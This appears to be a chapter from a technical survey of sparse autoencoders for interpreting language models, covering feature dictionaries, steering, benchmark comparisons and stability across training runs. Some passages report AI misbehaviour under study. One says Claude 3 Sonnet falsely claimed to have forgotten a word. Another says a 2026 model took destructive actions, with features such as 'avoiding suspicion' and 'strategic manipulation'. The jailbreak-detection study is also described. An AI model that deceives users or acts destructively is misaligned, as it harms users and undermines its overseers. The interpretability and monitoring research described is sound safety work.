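The main practical motive of Elhage and colleagues was safety. They wanted good reason to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. A probe can detect only properties that someone has thought to label, and the dangerous property may be one that nobody thought of. With a list of every feature, researchers could in principle check them all, including the "unknown unknowns". They could go through the neurons one by one if each feature had its own, but in a network with superposition they first have to find the directions that represent features.

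Even a complete list of features would not be enough. A model that understands stories about deception presumably has a feature for deception, so the presence of that feature doesn't show that the model deceives anyone. Elhage and colleagues therefore hoped to show that such features play no part in particular computations.

Templeton and colleagues give an example of how listing features in advance can mislead researchers. A network trained on the board game Othello represented whether the piece on each square belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Researchers studying the network had first assumed that it would represent whether the piece was black or white. Searching for features without labels doesn't require this kind of assumption.

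Bricken and colleagues also tried to build networks without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but the neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain why with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time. Its average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two situations.

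### How a sparse autoencoder works

The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and look for its directions afterwards. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does this by learning a list of directions, the *dictionary*, and rewriting each activation as a sum of a few of them. The dictionary is usually *overcomplete*, meaning it has more entries than the activation has dimensions.

Let *x* be the list of activations for one token. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder calculates how active each dictionary entry *i* is,

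*fᵢ*(*x*) = max(0, *eᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*),

and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions *dᵢ*,

*x̂* = *c* + Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*.

Here *eᵢ*, *bᵢ*, *dᵢ* and *c* are all learned. Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢ*(*x*) ‖*dᵢ*‖.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that most entries are zero for any given token. It includes the length of *dᵢ* because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making *fᵢ* small and *dᵢ* long.

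The training procedure is as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer for each token.
2. Pass a batch of these activations through the encoder and decoder.
3. Calculate the loss and adjust the SAE's weights to reduce it. The language model's own weights don't change.
4. Repeat with new batches. Bricken and colleagues also checked periodically for "dead" entries that had stopped being active, and reset them to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly.

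The example with three directions shows why the penalty is necessary. Because *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 0, adding the same amount to all three features leaves the stored numbers unchanged. The feature values (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (2, 1, 1) are all stored as (1, 0). All three give the same reconstruction error, but the penalty is lowest for (1, 0, 0), because its values have the smallest sum. Sparsity is the inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues said every unsupervised method needs, and it suits the data only if few features are present at a time.

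A search for the non-negative values with the smallest sum would recover even two features at full strength, because every other non-negative combination stored as (0.5, 0.87) has a larger sum than (1, 1, 0). An SAE's encoder can't do this for every pair, because it only applies one linear step and then sets negative values to zero. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs anyway, partly because they can handle very large data sets. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the language model itself can't access, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as a layer of the model.

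The penalty makes the SAE underestimate a feature's value even when it has found the right direction, an effect called *shrinkage*. Suppose an entry's direction has length 1, its correct value is 1, and λ = 0.2. Minimising (1 − *f*)² + 0.2*f* then gives *f* = 0.9. Templeton and colleagues thought that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

### A test with known features

In 2022, researchers first tried the method on artificial activations whose underlying features they knew. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and generated each data point by adding up about five of them, with random strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers then gave an SAE only the sums.

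To score the result, they found the dictionary entry with the highest cosine similarity to each true direction and averaged these similarities. The SAE recovered the true directions almost perfectly when the penalty weight was between about 0.03 and 0.3, with a dictionary up to eight times as large as the true number of features. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE still reconstructed the data well but did not find the right directions, so a low reconstruction error alone does not show that an SAE has worked.

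The same researchers also trained SAEs on a language model with 31 million parameters. They did not know the model's true feature directions, so they checked whether the entries of a smaller dictionary reappeared in larger ones. The average cosine similarity never rose much above 0.4, and they could not tell how large the dictionary should be. They suspected that too little training data was part of the problem.

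Randomly chosen directions are easier to analyse than learned ones, so Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained small networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons and trained an SAE on each network's activations. In every network, the SAE's entries matched the true features better than the neurons did. Networks trained from different random seeds arranged the same features differently across their neurons, but in networks with 16 or 32 neurons, the SAE codes were much more alike than the neuron activations. As the title suggests, Longon and colleagues see SAEs as a form of disentanglement. However, they gave each SAE exactly 64 entries to match the number of features, which is unknown for a real language model.

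### A language model with one layer

Bricken and colleagues used far more data and a much simpler language model, which had a single layer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of the model's activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 entries, and analysed one with 4,096 entries in detail.

One entry responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the entry was active and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. The entry missed some Arabic text, including the common prefix "al-", which a different entry covered. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the entry's activity and a separate measure of Arabic script was 0.74.

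Examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed this feature. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 inputs that activated them most. They found only one, and only one of its 20 inputs contained Arabic script. The neuron whose activity was most similar to the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They also trained a second language model from a different random seed, and its dictionary contained an Arabic feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

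An SAE could find patterns that exist in the text but play no role in the model. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by setting the Arabic entry to zero while the model was running, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the language model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of that SAE's entries responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The text alone therefore did not account for the trained model's richer features.

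Bricken and colleagues measured how much the dictionary left out by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides, and with the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5 percent. They warn that such percentages may be misleading, because explaining the last few percent may take a very large number of rare features.

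Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the same approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). They found interpretable directions in models with several layers, which gave Bricken and colleagues some reassurance.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was offering to customers at the time. They trained three dictionaries of different sizes on activations from the middle of the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

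| Dictionary entries | Share of dead entries |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | About 2% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million working entries.

Its best-known entry responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues then used the entry for *steering*, changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a direction. When they held the entry at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

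Another feature shows that an unlabelled search can find something useful that nobody was looking for. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, it said it had, although its design makes forgetting the word impossible. Just before this reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active, which they say they might not have predicted. When they held this feature at twice its highest value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. The case illustrates the safety motive, but only on one simple prompt, and Templeton and colleagues stress that their work doesn't show that any feature is useful for safety.

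The dictionary was also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60 percent of them. Rarity seems to be the main reason. In four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), a concept was more likely to have its own entry if it was common in the training data. The frequency needed was roughly one divided by the number of working entries. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries.

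When an entry is missing, the SAE can still keep some of the information by combining other entries. For example, entries for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. But someone reading through the dictionary would not find an entry for New York City. Templeton and colleagues thought their list might be orders of magnitude short of complete, and that finding every feature with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model. Their SAE therefore could not provide the complete list that Elhage and colleagues wanted.

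### Naming the entries

An SAE returns directions without names, so people name an entry after looking at the inputs that activate it, usually starting with those that activate it most. There are too many entries to describe by hand, so a second language model writes most of the descriptions.

Many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single thing if one looks only at the inputs that activate them most strongly. Bricken and colleagues therefore drew examples from the whole range of activity. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored how well an explanation fitted each of 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant he found the explanation quite convincing. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, because he usually could not even guess what a neuron represented.

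To test names on a larger scale, Bricken and colleagues had Claude write an explanation of a feature or neuron from examples of its activity, then predict its activity on new text using only that explanation. A vague or mistaken explanation leads to poor predictions. They compared 540 predictions for each feature or neuron with the true values, and the predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

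They also tested whether the names fitted what the entries do to the model's output, which the SAE never sees during training. Claude read an entry's explanation and judged whether the entry would make a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Templeton and colleagues checked some names in more detail. One entry became active on a Python program with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". It also responded to similar errors in other programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. They concluded that it represents errors in code rather than typos in general. When they raised its activity on a correct program, the model produced a false error message. When they lowered it on the faulty program, the model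 gave the output that the program would have produced without the mistake.

Such tests mostly show whether the named concept is present when the entry is active. It is harder to test whether the entry is active whenever the concept is present, because Templeton and colleagues had no reliable way to collect unbiased examples of an abstract concept. An entry may also represent something narrower than its name suggests. The Arabic entry, for example, misses "al-".

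Names also make it possible to search the dictionary, and labelled data can help find entries that the SAE learned without labels. Templeton and colleagues usually entered a prompt about a topic and looked at the most active entries. To find an entry for unsafe code among a million others, however, they trained a linear classifier on the entries' activity, using a small set of programs already sorted into secure and vulnerable ones.

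A description can use only concepts that people or the describing model already have. Elhage and colleagues avoided defining features as concepts that people understand. Their example was AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes, which might rely on an important chemical structure that people would not recognise at first. An SAE could find the direction for such a structure, but perhaps no one could name it.

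### From activity to influence

Hundreds of entries can be active on one token, and the most active ones are not always the ones that determine the answer. Templeton and colleagues therefore estimated each entry's *attribution*, its influence on the model's choice between two possible next tokens:

*fᵢ*(*x*) × (*dᵢ* · *g*).

Here *g* is the gradient, the rate at which the model's preference for one token over the other changes with each activation. An entry has a large attribution if it is active and its direction strongly shifts that preference toward either token.

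Templeton and colleagues tried attribution on the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", comparing the correct answer, Sacramento, with Albany. The five most influential entries represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers entry was only the 70th most active and the California entry the 97th, so ranking by activity alone would have hidden them. They then switched off each active entry in turn to measure its effect directly. Of the ten entries with the largest effects, eight were among the top ten by attribution, but only three were among the top ten by activity. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps.

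In 2026, Anthropic uses this kind of analysis when it examines new models before release. Its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on the model's internals. The section covers large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It also analyses the model's overly aggressive actions, including the internal representations behind destructive actions and the role of features for "transgressive action".

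According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, Anthropic trained an SAE on a version of the model from late in training, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. It used gradient attributions to select the influential features, which have names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

In this use, researchers can start from a suspicious action and ask which features contributed to it, so they don't need a complete dictionary. But the dictionary still needs a feature for whatever caused the action. Otherwise, the cause can appear only indirectly, through related features whose names may describe something else.

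## Testing sparse autoencoders on concepts that are already known

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by labelling text for concepts that people already understand and checking how well the SAE recovers them. They use known concepts because nobody has the true list of a language model's features to compare with the SAE's dictionary. As with the β-VAE, researchers use the labels to score the SAE but not to train it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with four concepts at once and also checked whether steering one concept affected the other three.

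### Four concepts in every sentence

Mueller and colleagues generated their text with a grammar that fills sentence patterns with randomly chosen words. It produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, each labelled for all four concepts.

| Concept | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Voice | Active, passive |
| Tense | Present, past |
| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | News, science, fantasy, other |

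For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. As with artificial images, the labels are exact because the grammar set the values. The researchers could also control which values occurred together. In the main experiments, they raised the correlation between science and positive sentiment from 0 to 1 in the training sentences but kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test sentences.

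They ran the sentences through two trained language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. The *ReLU SAE* is close to the version described in the previous section. A *top-k SAE* keeps only the *k* most active entries for each token (*k* = 128 here) and sets the rest to zero. *SpADE* computes an entry's activity from the distance between the activation and a learned point. A *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE) trains on the difference between the activations of two sentences, much as Ada-GVAE learned from pairs of images. They also tested SAEs that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text.

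For the supervised comparison, Mueller and colleagues trained a linear probe for each value of a concept, such as "past tense". Each probe detected its own value almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on unrelated concepts. This shows that all four concepts were easy to read from the activations, so an SAE that misses one has missed something the model represents.

### One concept per feature, about ten features per concept

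The first score was a version of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each value, the researchers found the SAE feature whose activity correlated best with it, then averaged these correlations. The probes did much better than the SAEs until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached 0.9. SSAEs and top-k SAEs did best among the methods without labels. The SSAEs' score held steady even when the two values were completely correlated in training, as their theory predicts.

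The ready-made SAEs did about as well as the best SAEs trained on sentences that varied in only these four concepts. In a second experiment, where past tense was correlated with passive voice, the ready-made SAEs were far better at recovering past tense. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for.

The DCI scores showed why single features correlated poorly with the concepts. All the SAE designs had high disentanglement and informativeness but low completeness. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Mueller and colleagues estimated how many by training probes on limited numbers of features. For most designs, accuracy levelled off at about ten features, but with ReLU SAEs it was still rising between ten and fifty.

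### Steering one feature changes several concepts

From these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. Changing one feature might have only a weak effect on its concept, because other features also represent it, but it should leave the other concepts alone. They tested this as follows:

1. For each value, choose the feature whose activity correlates best with it.
2. While the model processes a sentence, set this feature to five times its highest activity in the training data. Keep the other features and the SAE's reconstruction error as they were.
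3. Use a probe on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every value change.

Let Δ*ᵢⱼ* be the change in value *j* after steering the feature for value *i*. The feature's *selectivity* is

|Δ*ᵢᵢ*| / Σ*ⱼ* |Δ*ᵢⱼ*|,

where the sum covers only the values of other concepts. *Independence* replaces Δ*ᵢⱼ* with Δ*ⱼᵢ*, so it compares the intended effect on a value with the effects of steering the features for other concepts. Both scores are ratios and can exceed 1. At exactly 1, the intended effect is as large as all the unintended ones together.

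The table gives mean scores, with the best score for any single feature or value in brackets. The correlation is between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
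| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

At a selectivity of 0.29, the unintended effects add up to 3.4 times the intended one. For a positive-sentiment feature, they are spread over eight values (two voices, two tenses and four domains), so each averages a little over 40 percent of the effect on positive sentiment. At 0.84, the highest mean selectivity in the table, each would average about 15 percent. A few features were much more selective than the average for their SAE. Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective, so correlation can't be the main cause of the side effects.

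Correlations in the data used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could affect what the model wrote when it was steered. Mueller and colleagues steered Pythia towards positive sentiment with an SAE whose training data always paired positive sentiment with science. Pythia continued the prompt "It has been found that" with a remark about a high-fidelity material in an air-conditioning system.

To test whether the side effects came from features interfering with one another, the researchers steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sums predicted the combined effects almost perfectly, with an *R*² between 0.98 and 1.00. For example, if steering the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 2 and of positive sentiment by 0.5, and steering the positive feature raises them by 0.3 and 1.5, then steering both raises science by 2.3 and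 positive sentiment by 2. Each feature affects both concepts even though the two features don't interact.

Because the effects add up, a second edit could in principle cancel a known side effect, much as Shen and colleagues removed gender from the age direction in a GAN.

### Why clean detection doesn't guarantee clean control

An SAE detects a feature with its encoder, but steering uses the feature's direction in the decoder. MCC and DCI depend only on the encoder's output, so replacing every decoder direction with a random one would not change either score, but it would change the effect of steering.

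The best direction for detecting a concept can be a bad one for steering it. Suppose, for example, that a model represents sentiment *s* and tense *t* in two numbers, as *s*(1, 0) + *t*(0.6, 0.8). The two directions overlap, so to read sentiment without interference from tense, a probe has to take the dot product with (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). The matching vector for tense is (0, 1.25).

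| Vector added to the activation | Change in sentiment | Change in tense |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the model's sentiment direction | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −0.75), the probe's direction | 1.56 | −0.94 |

The probe detects sentiment perfectly, but steering along its direction also changes the tense. Steering with an SAE's decoder avoids this mistake because the decoder is trained to reconstruct the activations. But the decoder direction may be slightly wrong, and even if it is right, later layers may use it to compute other concepts.

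Later layers can't explain all the side effects that Mueller and colleagues found. Their SSAEs changed the last layer, which is also the layer the probe read, and still had a mean selectivity of only 0.29 to 0.50. The SSAE directions must therefore have overlapped with what the probe used to detect other concepts. The SSAEs' perfect additivity was also to be expected in this setup, because a linear probe adds up changes to the layer it reads.

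Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had earlier found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated influence on the final probe. The effects became larger but slightly less selective, because this method picks features for a large effect on the target, regardless of their effects on anything else.

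### AxBench: five hundred concepts

A larger comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), found the same gap between detection and control. It tested SAEs, probes, prompting and other methods at two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. The 500 concepts for each layer came from automatically written labels for features in existing SAEs. A language model wrote examples with and without each concept, and the test examples included decoys that used a related word in a different sense.

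The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a second language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
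|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE entry chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE entry chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs. Like the probe, the researchers' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction per concept from labels, but it trains that direction for detection and steering together. Its steering score was more than five times the probe's.

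The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Using labelled examples to choose the entry raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contained an entry that fitted a name better than the one labelled with it. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic names account for at least part of the SAEs' low scores. However, better-fitting entries did not improve steering. The detection task may also have been fairly easy, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

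Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) replaced the automatic names with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They measured how often each SAE entry was active in a post and matched it to the tag it predicted best. They then filtered the entries by an estimate of their effect on the model's output and kept the fifty best matches from each forum. On several forums, these entries steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting. Dropping the filter made little difference, which suggests that entries chosen for detection can steer well after all.

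But Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches between entries and tags, whereas AxBench started from a fixed list of concepts. Their result shows that some entries both detect and steer a concept, but not that any given concept has one. Prompting improved too, so part of the improvement may come from simpler concepts such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

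### A dictionary built with labels

A probe is a demanding comparison for an SAE, but it doesn't show how good a whole dictionary could be. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) therefore used labels to build a dictionary for one task. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once.

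Earlier research on how GPT-2 solves this task had identified three important attributes: the name to be given as the answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues gave each value of each attribute a direction. For the answer "Mary", it is

average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all sentences.

The activation for any sentence is approximately the overall average plus three such directions, one per attribute. To change the answer from Mary to John, one subtracts Mary's direction and adds John's. El Harzli and colleagues used the same arithmetic to swap hair colours in prompts for Stable Diffusion.

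Makelov and colleagues made the same edits with the SAEs by removing one entry and adding another. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same next word as it did with activations from a sentence that contained the new value. The entries didn't have to match the three attributes one by one, since an SAE might divide the task in a different but equally useful way. To catch edits that overwrote everything, the researchers also measured how much of the activation the removed entry accounted for. For instance, an entry for one exact combination of names and order could change the answer without separating the edited attribute from the others.

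When the researchers replaced activations with the reconstructions of an ordinary SAE trained on the task's own sentences, GPT-2 could still do the task well. Edits made with the same SAE were much worse than those made with the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on general text did worse on both tests. Two newer designs, gated and top-k SAEs, came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when the researchers could choose the entries that made the best edit, regardless of what those entries seemed to represent.

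The newer designs succeeded partly because the researchers knew the task. They trained the designs only on sentences from the task and let the top-k SAE use three entries at a time, which was also the number of attributes. SAEs for large language models have to cover all kinds of text, and no one knows how many features each token needs.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The prompts included *jailbreaks*, which are tricks meant to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The final test used jailbreaks that were not in the detectors' training data.

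Ordinary probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, and probes that used SAE features did worse. Smith and colleagues had reason to expect SAEs to help. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activations, including some that predict harmful intent only in the training examples. A probe limited to a few interpretable SAE features should have less opportunity to pick up such accidental patterns. Partly because of the SAE probes' weaker results, the researchers gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, at least for now.

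Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for other tasks where probes on SAE features might have an advantage, such as finding misleading correlations or bad labels in a data set. Simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers found a strong method for comparison. They don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

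### How the scores themselves can mislead

A score such as MCC or DCI can be high for a bad code or low for a good one. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Who Guards the Guardians?* by computing codes directly from known factors. This avoided the complications of training, and it meant they knew how well each code separated the factors before they scored it.

MCC is too generous when the factors are correlated. Let *x* be height and *y* foot length, both in standard deviations from their averages, and consider the code (*x* + ½*y*, *y* + ½*x*). Both numbers mix the two factors. If the correlation between the factors is ρ, a formula from Joshi and colleagues gives

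MCC = (1 + ½ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

| Correlation between height and foot length | MCC of the mixed code |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

The code mixes the factors in the same way in every row. Its MCC score rises because strongly correlated factors are nearly interchangeable, so a mixture of them correlates well with either one. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for entangled codes. DCI disentanglement had the opposite problem and dropped almost to zero after only moderate mixing.

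Neither MCC nor DCI disentanglement reliably detects missing factors. If a code keeps one of ten independent factors perfectly and loses the other nine, MCC is still 1, because it scores only the pairs it can match. With unlimited data, DCI disentanglement is also 1, because no number in the code helps predict the lost factors, and they therefore don't affect the weighted average. With the limited samples in the experiment, DCI disentanglement did fall as factors were removed, while MCC stayed at 1. DCI's informativeness score would reveal the loss, but researchers don't always report it.

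A large code can also get a high MCC by chance, because there are more numbers to choose from when looking for the best match. For *m* random numbers and *n* examples, the best correlation with a given factor is roughly

√(2 ln *m* / *n*).

When Joshi and colleagues tested MCC on noise, with half as many random numbers as examples, the score was 0.83. They warn against trusting MCC when the size of the code is more than a tenth of the number of examples. Their formula suggests that this rule is too strict for large codes, because the number of examples affects the score much more than the size of the code does. For 4,096 random numbers and 500 examples, the formula gives a score of only 0.18. With the same code size, the score reaches 0.5 only when the sample is as small as 67 examples.

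Mueller and colleagues' MCC figures avoid two of these problems. They chose the best feature for each value on the training sentences and computed its correlation on the test sentences, so a lucky match in training would not have raised the score. The concepts in the test sentences were also uncorrelated. But MCC may have underrated their SAEs, because it matches each concept to only one feature. Joshi and colleagues found that as a code spread each factor over more numbers, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, although the factors could still be recovered completely.

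The SAEs' high disentanglement is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect their size. Joshi and colleagues found that, for a code that mixed five factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the code grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. An SAE has far more entries than the four concepts in Mueller and colleagues' test. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models' raw activations also had many more numbers than there were concepts and did not score highly.

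### Is this the right test for a discovery tool?

A defender of SAEs could object that all these comparisons use concepts someone had already listed, which is where an SAE has least to offer. If a concept is known and labelled examples exist, a probe is the obvious choice, whereas SAEs are meant to find concepts nobody has listed.

The researchers may also choose the wrong concepts. Makelov and colleagues call this a central limitation of their own method, because the model may use attributes other than the ones they impose. For example, the Othello-playing network from the previous section represented pieces by whose turn it was, not by colour. If it is black's turn in half of the test positions and white's in the other half, the network's feature has no correlation with a piece's colour. An SAE that found exactly the right feature would therefore score zero if the researchers tested it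 for colour.

Even a correct list of factors isn't always the only correct one. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and current and resistance together determine the voltage. A code with only temperature and current therefore contains all the information, but seems to be missing two factors when compared with the full list. Feature splitting is ambiguous in a similar way, because ten features for one listed concept could be fragments of it or narrower concepts that the model distinguishes.

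This objection applies less to the harmful-intent test, where the researchers used SAEs because they hoped for better results on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The other tests are still useful too. When a probe detects past tense almost perfectly, the information must be in the activations, so researchers can measure how much of it an SAE's features miss. They can't do this for a concept nobody has thought of. If an unknown concept were split over ten features in the same way, someone reading the dictionary would find ten partial patterns and might not recognise that they belong together.

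Side effects matter however a feature was found. Suppose researchers suppress a feature named "strategic manipulation" and a model stops behaving badly. If the same edit also changes several unrelated concepts, the experiment doesn't show that manipulation caused the behaviour. Tests with several labelled concepts can show how common these side effects are. However, Mueller and colleagues' generated sentences are much simpler than the text on which researchers normally use SAEs.

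Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. Tense and sentiment occur in almost every text, and Templeton and colleagues found that common concepts were more likely to get their own dictionary entries. If an SAE does badly on these concepts, it will probably do worse on rare ones. However, even an SAE that recovers past tense perfectly could still miss a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

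## Judging features when nobody has a list of the right ones

Researchers can check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the same features when they train it again on the same activations. This takes more computing time, but it doesn't require labels or a list of the correct features. Suppose one SAE has a feature for misleading the user and the other has none. Someone who had trained only the first would draw a different conclusion about the model from someone who had trained only the second.

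### Two dictionaries from the same data

The entries of a dictionary have no fixed order, so a comparison has to start by working out which entries correspond. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 entries and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed. The comparison had three steps:

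1. Pair each entry of one SAE with exactly one entry of the other, so that the average cosine similarity of the paired decoder directions is as high as possible.
2. Do the same with the encoder directions.
3. Count an entry as shared if it has the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this test, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their entries. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 entries shared only 30 percent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35 percent of the entries in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

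Some of these unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. Entries that appeared with more seeds usually had better explanations, but many that appeared with only one seed had good ones too. A single dictionary therefore probably lacks interpretable features that training with another seed would have produced. Longer training increased the overlap, but a larger dictionary reduced it.

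Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reporting a score of 0.80 for top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M. This score is the average similarity of the paired decoder directions, not the share of entries that match. With an average of 0.80, all the pairs reach a threshold of 0.7 if each has a similarity of 0.8, but only half do if half the pairs have a similarity of 1 and the rest 0.6. Their SAEs also had half as many entries as Paulo and Belrose's, were trained on a different part of the model, and used the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

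The two papers differ on which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between top-k SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Settings may explain part of the difference, since Song and colleagues tuned every design for agreement before comparing them.

They also found that agreement depended strongly on how often an entry was active.

| Activations per million tokens | Number of entries | Average similarity between runs |
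|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

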